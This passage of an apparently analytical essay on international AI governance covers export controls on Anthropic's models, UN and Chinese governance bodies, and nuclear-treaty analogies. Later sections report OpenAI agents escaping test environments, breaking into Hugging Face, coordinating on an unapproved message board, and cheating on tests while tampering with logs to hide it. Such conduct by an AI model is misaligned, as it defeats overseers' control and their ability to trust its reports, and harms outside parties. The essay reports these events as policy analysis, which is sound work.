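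The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably combined two existing powers. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can also require a single company to get a licence immediately by sending it a letter, without the usual public consultation, as it had done to block chip sales to China.

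It is much less clear what Anthropic was exporting. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the closest thing to a controlled product, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer asks a question. The government could argue instead that dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Harvard Law Review notes that the Biden rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded that rule.

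The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a usable cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports other explanations, including anger that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

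Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

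An executive order issued shortly before the letter had ruled out mandatory licensing and called for a voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress argues that after the June order the framework was "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article from October, also describes a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

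The June order is encouraging for anyone who wants dangerous models off the market quickly, because one government removed two models from worldwide use in an evening, while diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons. But foreign governments and companies had no say in the decision and could not appeal it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The order came four months after Kratsios had told them that what American companies built would be theirs.

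The United States has lost a nuclear customer in a similar way. In 1963 it agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant for 30 years. A 1978 law then required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over in the early 1980s. The new condition was reasonable as nonproliferation policy, but India did not change its position, and other buyers learned that American terms could change after the sale.

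### Chinese models in American companies

The government could withdraw Fable and Mythos because Anthropic had not published their weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so controls have to apply at some other point. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, and many of those models' users are American.

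In April 2026, two House committees began investigating the national security and cybersecurity risks of American companies' use of Chinese AI models, starting with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the developers that worry the committees. The committees' chairmen wrote to DoorDash in July. They conceded that both large technology firms and start-ups may choose such models because they can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise, according to the Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

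The ease of copying AI models is a serious difficulty for supplier control. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but not of finished models. A Chinese company with enough chips to train one good model can give it to the whole world, including countries that could never have trained their own. Nuclear exporters did not have this problem, because their competitors could not copy a reactor for free.

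Developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model on them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) cites a White House statement that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale. If so, selling access to a model can partly undo the effect of withholding chips.

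### Whether delay is worth the cost

Defenders of export controls can accept all this and reply that they only need to slow China down. The White House gave one reason in the Action Plan, predicting that the risks in American models would be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. A lead of a few months would give American agencies time to learn what a new model can do, and companies time to fix their software before others can attack it.

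Fair evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their latest model had less world knowledge than its leading competitors because they had trained it with less compute. The next month Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less, and described a shortage of compute for research. These people have some interest in blaming Washington, but they also had reason to play down their problems to impress investors, and their accounts agree.

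The size of the delay is harder to establish. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but nobody can say how much of that gap the controls caused. American companies started earlier and spend far more. Kratsios put the 2026 infrastructure plans of the four largest at nearly $700 billion. Smuggling and legal sales have also weakened the controls, so the record does not show what strict controls would have done.

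Cutting off a country's supplies also gives it more reason to make its own. At the Security Council in 2025, China's vice foreign minister condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the American controls, and Pakistan's defence minister predicted that attempts to monopolise the advantage would fail. That September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine ASML makes, though it had not yet produced working chips. However, China had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, and progress has been slow. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

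The nuclear embargo on India after 1974 held back its electricity supply more than its weapons program, which suggests that governments should ask what exactly their controls will delay. Suppliers cut off most nuclear trade, and India had to finish and copy Canadian reactor designs by itself. It had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and reached less than 3,000. But it kept its weapons option and tested five more devices in 1998, and by then it had built an industry that foreign suppliers could no longer shut down. Chip controls could have a similar effect, because a government short of chips can reserve them for its army and leave ordinary companies without.

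Supplier groups have dealt with new producers mainly by recruiting them. In the early 1980s China, then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium. Its nonproliferation record improved as it moved towards membership, though the reactors it supplied to Pakistan show the limits of recruitment. If China becomes a major exporter of AI chips as well as models, a coalition without it will control a shrinking share of the supply.

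## The case for a universal regime under the United Nations

When suppliers control access, most countries must accept their terms or go without. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10%. Supporters of a universal regime argue that these countries will not accept rules they had no part in making, and that AI crosses borders too easily for a few governments to manage it alone.

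### Development, voice and influence

The governments and officials who argue for a UN regime want different things from it. Many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, a policy institute set up by developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

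Other demands are for an equal voice. The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates jointly for developing countries at the UN, wants frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", according to a UN meeting record. A country could receive plenty of foreign AI and still have no say in how it works. UN officials support the demand for a voice, but they also stand to gain from it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes UN agencies competing for responsibility over AI as donor money shrinks. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries.

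China presents its proposals as an answer to these demands, and it also gains influence from them. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes Chinese diplomacy as moving from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) adds a commercial motive, arguing that if other countries adopt Beijing's approach to regulation, Chinese companies will export their models more easily and American companies will face higher costs. The White House hopes to gain a similar advantage by spreading American standards.

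China's offer could still be useful even if it serves China's interests, so its size matters. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Divided evenly among the 134 countries in Oweke's bloc, that is seven or eight places per country each year.

### The bargain in the NPT

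Supporters of a universal regime take their main historical lesson from the NPT. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and required members to help each other develop it. Article VI committed every member, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

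The superpowers had not planned to promise this much. The identical drafts they submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-nuclear countries pressed for a binding article, and the next draft, in January 1968, included one. But the bargain remained uneven, because inspectors check the non-nuclear countries' compliance, while Article VI has no deadline and nobody to check compliance with it.

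Many non-nuclear countries say the five have not kept their promise. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, and as part of the deal the nuclear powers agreed to finish negotiations by 1996 on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Negotiators met that deadline, but the United States and China never ratified the test ban, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the ban is still not in force. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty that outlaws nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

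The nuclear powers can reply that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But Washington and Moscow made most of that reduction through their own agreements and decisions, and no treaty has limited their arsenals since New START expired.

### The 2026 review conference

The dispute over Iran was the main reason the NPT review conference failed in May 2026, but the treaty's five nuclear powers had already weakened the draft's text on disarmament. The Arms Control Association reports that they worked together to remove specific disarmament steps, even while they quarrelled in public. The United States accused China of building up its forces and of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, and China said it had "no interest" in the multilateral talks that the United States proposed.

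The last draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that they had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". The United States had tried to remove a call for the five nuclear powers to ratify the test ban, but the non-nuclear countries kept it in. The draft would also have let members question the nuclear powers about their national reports at the next conference. None of this was adopted, because the conference ended without agreement.

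The conference president then asked for at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the treaty's reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China's role is awkward for its claim to speak for excluded countries, because it is one of the five privileged states in the nuclear regime.

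Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, complains that members have now failed three times in a row to agree on "a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament". But only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still support it strongly in words but do little to follow through. The unequal bargain has therefore done more to prevent new agreements and erode goodwill than to drive members out.

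This gives countries good reason to be careful about an AI treaty, even if it doesn't show that they will reject unequal rules. A government asked to give up advanced AI in exchange for access to its benefits would want the treaty to specify how much it would receive and when, but it might struggle to get those terms. In the 1960s Sweden and West Germany could probably have built a bomb, so other countries had reason to offer something in return for their promise not to. Few countries today could train a frontier model, so most have less to bargain with.

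### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. A draft of the founding resolution in the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited both bodies to non-military AI.

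The panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and cannot make rules. Even so, the United States demanded a recorded vote on its members in February 2026 and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

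Governments also disagreed about how involved they should be in the science. On the UN's climate panel, they help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the AI panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They mostly prevailed, so the AI panel can report every year, but governments that did not help write or approve its findings may find them easier to ignore. Independence from companies was less controversial in principle, though four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

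The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central problem. Governments need evidence to make good rules, but they may lose their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

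The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, with less scientific review. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel had published an account of the episode by September, which is unusually fast for a UN scientific body.

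### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Participants could discuss AI and compare experience but not adopt rules. The United States took part despite its vote in February, sending an adviser from the White House science office, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty.

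António Guterres made the most ambitious proposal. As a session chair recalled in a United Nations transcript, he stressed the need for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. But his proposal is missing from the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the Dialogue's chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as:

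- AI's promise for development, if countries build their own capacity;
- the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, especially the protection of children;
- the need for governments, companies and others to cooperate.

Countries were thus closest to agreeing on development and furthest from agreeing on controlling the most advanced models. A second session will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

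### China's new organisation

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for wider access to computing infrastructure, open-source technology and training. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. By November it had 38 founding members, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

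Although China presents the organisation as support for the UN, Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa have joined, but the United States and EU members have not.

Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article (2026). Any state may apply to join. The organisation will deal only with civilian AI, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and coordinate policies and technical standards. Its council decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. In a council of 38, as few as 18 votes could pass a decision, so no single country would have a veto. The agreement takes effect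 once three countries ratify it, and China did so first, on 6 November.

Anonymous participants at a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would limit what a member may build, so China has accepted no visible restraint on its own developers. The participants also thought WAICO had attracted few African countries, but this looks wrong. The membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* has 10 African countries among the first 29 members and 13 among the 37 that had joined by August.

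Developing countries have so far gained more from Chinese companies than from Chinese diplomacy. Participants in the same discussion suggested that most of China's help had come through open models, which anyone can adapt. They also saw commercial pressure making Chinese companies less open. A country that relies on those models has no guarantee that the next version will be free, and the WAICO agreement does not appear to provide one.

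### Legitimacy before rules

Universal bodies are slow, and this is a more serious objection than China's motives. Governments promised the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, but the Dialogue first met 22 months later, and its next session is ten months after that. The panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months, which would mean roughly three- to sixfold growth between the two sessions.

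Broad participation also makes agreement harder. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that inclusiveness gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it struggle to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Magliveras observes that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

Defenders answer that the UN has to establish legitimacy and a shared account of the science before it can make rules. When the panel published its report, Guterres said the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous are unlikely to agree on limits, and a government that distrusts American and Chinese companies may believe a panel drawn from every region. Interest has also grown, with 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raising AI in September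 2026, compared with five in 2022.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the natural precedent. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Global emissions still rose for decades, even as the science became much clearer. Shared evidence helped governments agree that there was a problem, but it did much less to settle who should bear the cost of addressing it.

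The NPT began as a draft that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on. Other countries demanded changes, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the result by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The wider membership improved the treaty and gave it a legitimacy that the two superpowers could not have supplied. The UN could do the same for AI if the United States and China first agreed on a substantive proposal.

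## Whether AI is too unlike weapons for the lessons to apply

Advocates of all five positions draw lessons from older technologies, several of them weapons. Some scholars think comparing AI to weapons is misleading. If they are right, an AI treaty would address the wrong problem even if inspectors could check compliance and rivals would sign it.

### The argument from difference

AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. Nuclear technology is much narrower. It supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about nuclear power usually return to nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison focuses too much on weapons and too little on AI's economic uses. They take seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of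 mass destruction, but they note that having more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, and that doctorates are not regulated as weapons.

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so nuclear suppliers have something to withhold. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel and see no equivalent input in AI. Chips come closest, but smuggling, Chinese chipmaking and better algorithms all make controls on them less effective. A trained model is software, and its owner often profits by distributing it. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most companies, criminals and armies, controlling the best ones achieves little.

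An old AI model does not transform a country's position the way even one crude nuclear weapon does. AI becomes more valuable gradually as its quality improves, as aircraft and engines do, so there is no obvious line that a treaty could forbid countries to cross. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create such a line by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

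*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects further objections from other scholars. Private companies lead AI research, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI improves faster than international institutions can respond. No event has shown everyone the dangers of AI as plainly as the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed those of nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn still want rules for AI, modeled on those of bodies that make widely available technology safe, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. They think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from developing such rules.

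### Which differences are new

Chemistry is used throughout the economy, so negotiators defined chemical weapons by their purpose. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The BWC has a similar definition. A weapons treaty can therefore cover a widely used technology without banning it. This approach suits AI less well, because inspectors can compare a factory's chemical stocks with its needs, but the same AI model can help both a hospital and someone planning a poisoning.

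The Chemical Weapons Convention also had to cover private industry, and its inspectors have visited commercial plants since the late 1990s. But most companies made only ordinary products that someone might misuse. Governments owned the chemical weapons, whereas private companies own the most capable AI models.

The BWC has always had to deal with copying, since microbes multiply and scientists publish their methods. Encryption is an even closer precedent for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades. Determined foreign users obtained it anyway, and American software companies lost sales to competitors. Engineers also built deliberately weak versions for export, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in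 2023. Vermeer warns against any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

Copying AI could be more dangerous than either precedent suggests. Making a virus from a copied recipe still takes a laboratory and some skill, but a downloaded model is ready to use for anyone with the hardware to run it. Encryption software was also ready to use, but it could do much less harm.

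No weapons treaty has had to keep up with a technology that changes as fast as AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its list of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and a year after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the list. AI may also speed up its own development. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told senators that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

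AI's lack of a disaster like Hiroshima is less unusual. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because telegraph lines crossed borders. They did not need a disaster to persuade them. Biologists have also agreed on precautions against a danger nobody had yet seen. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, feared they might create microbes that cause cancer, and paused some experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume safely.

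Vermeer attributes that success to a small community facing a narrow technical question. Scientists later failed to agree on editing human embryos, which raised harder ethical issues, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. AI developers are more like the scientists in that later debate, who were divided. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI research, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

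Only AI can hide its own behaviour from inspectors. With uranium, inspectors need to worry only about deception by its owners. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. An honest government could therefore break an AI agreement without knowing it, and none of the four older regimes offers much guidance on that problem.

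### When states can limit a dual-use technology

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, and states have limited many of them, so calling AI "dual-use" does not show that a treaty would fail. In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe place technologies on two scales to try to explain which ones states have limited.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating.

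Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it depends partly on how cheaply they can adopt it. The more integrated a technology is, the more a state risks revealing when it lets a rival inspect it. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about many other military and commercial products, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

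States can usually handle either of these problems alone. They accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because there was little else for inspectors to discover. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise warships from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them.

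They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it.

A technology's place on the scales can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked visibly different, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections. Satellites moved the other way, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons.

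| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Military use | Civilian use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Hard | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hard | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
| AI | Hard | Becoming wide | Becoming wide | Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail |

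Vaynman and Volpe put biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it, though by their account both kinds of weapon had a narrow military role and both industries were widespread. Something else must have contributed to the different outcomes. Company attitudes are a plausible candidate, since American chemical makers supported inspections and drug companies opposed them.

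AI might belong in the dead zone. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build AI models for attacking computer networks. An inspector in a data centre would see the same chips whether a model was planning attacks or answering customers. Developers would train a model on the same computer code for attack or defence, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help someone repair or exploit it. Security companies and military hackers would run the model in much the same way, and switching from defence to attack might take one new instruction. To catch a violation, the inspector would have to examine the model and the records of its use. But the same model might also write a bank's software and plan an army's supply routes, so the inspection would reveal far more than the agreement covered.

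Vaynman and Volpe would therefore have states regulate the use of such technology rather than its possession. Klyman and Piliero make a similar case for agreed conduct. The UN's cyber norm against damaging critical infrastructure takes this approach, but its weakness is that governments can respond only after the damage is done.

This forecast for AI is less well supported than the findings on older weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much of military AI is of this kind. Their forecast also concerns limits on military uses. A ceiling on all very large training runs, like the one MIRI proposes, would avoid one of the two problems, because inspectors would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one. They would mainly need to know how big a run was, though they might still learn secrets while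 finding out.

### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Hatz found 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and then following up reference lists. They deal with four problems:

- controlling a powerful technology in its early years;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
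- safety regulation within countries.

Hatz excluded work that discussed the comparison without properly examining a nuclear case and work that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample favours people who found the comparison useful. Most of the studies that considered an "IAEA for AI" still stressed its limits.

The studies often use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In one study, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In another, Toby Ord recalls that Soviet spies penetrated the project that built the first atomic bomb, and he advises developers not to count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute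 safety work.

Nuclear history also supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it to AI, arguing that each power could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, which might deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence.

Hatz concludes that neither use requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to copying nuclear institutions, and Hatz's review gives that objection considerable support. A warning from nuclear history is also relevant only if AI is similar in some way. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, matters for AI only if one country has a lead that its rivals fear.

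Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and says the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can track, nuclear institutions are a reasonable guide. If the dangers are small, companies and engineers could govern it as they govern the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would rather have researchers and governments develop norms together, as they did for genetic engineering, than impose the kind of aggressive controls that failed for encryption.

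A single AI capability can move from the first of these conditions to the last. Frontier models need enormous data centres, but Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people think open models are only three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. The nuclear comparison may therefore hold for the newest models, but only for months at a time. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give a country this kind of delay, and ask how it would use the time.

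### The Hugging Face break-in as a shock

Vermeer suggested in 2024 that a pause in AI research might have a better chance after an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test of this so far. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and by Painter's account about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated for days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

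OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*, but the damage was small. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable.

Americans already supported AI regulation before the news broke. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a Fox News poll in May called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026), published about a week before the news, found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a vast majority again supported independent safety benchmarks that October, but support was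 already too high to rise much.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* records a rise in the share of people angry about AI, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That rise happened over nearly two years, so the break-in may have had little to do with it. How much voters care about AI would be a better measure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that in early June 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. If the break-in worked as a shock, that 6% should have risen sharply.

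The effect on officials is easier to see. Within two weeks of the news, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). At the Senate hearing in September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies also reacted, urging the government not to ban open-weight models.

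These disputes were mostly about American law, but the old disagreement over international restraint continued. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government which censors the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The public had different priorities. In an October poll, about 80% of adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

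The break-in has not so far had the effect that Hiroshima had, but Hiroshima did not produce quick agreement either. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years, four more countries tested nuclear weapons, and the NPT opened for signature only in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. A frightening event may make bold proposals respectable, as happened in 1946, without giving rivals a reason to accept them.

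### What would settle the dispute

Whether the lessons apply depends partly on the gap between the best models and freely available ones. If dangerous abilities still require large clusters of chips a year or more after they first appear, suppliers have something worth withholding. If small teams can reproduce them within weeks on ordinary hardware, Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, and encryption is the better precedent.

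Developers could also test whether AI has to stay in the dead zone. If they could remove a model's ability to attack networks without making it worse at ordinary programming, military and civilian versions would become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. Two governments could hold a mock inspection of a data centre, then ask their security services what the visitors had learned. Pollsters could measure changes in public opinion by asking the same question before and after the next serious incident.

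Horowitz and Kahn concede that a lead in AI might become decisive with superintelligence, but it is much harder to find out in advance whether it can. The clearest proof would be a country gaining such a lead, and by then its rivals would have little left to bargain with.

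## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Inspectors can reassure a government about its rivals only if they see enough to notice cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy. In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, and American officials later acknowledged that their intelligence agencies had used the mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the buildings those services used. Iraq would therefore have had reason to keep the inspectors out even if it had no weapons to hide.

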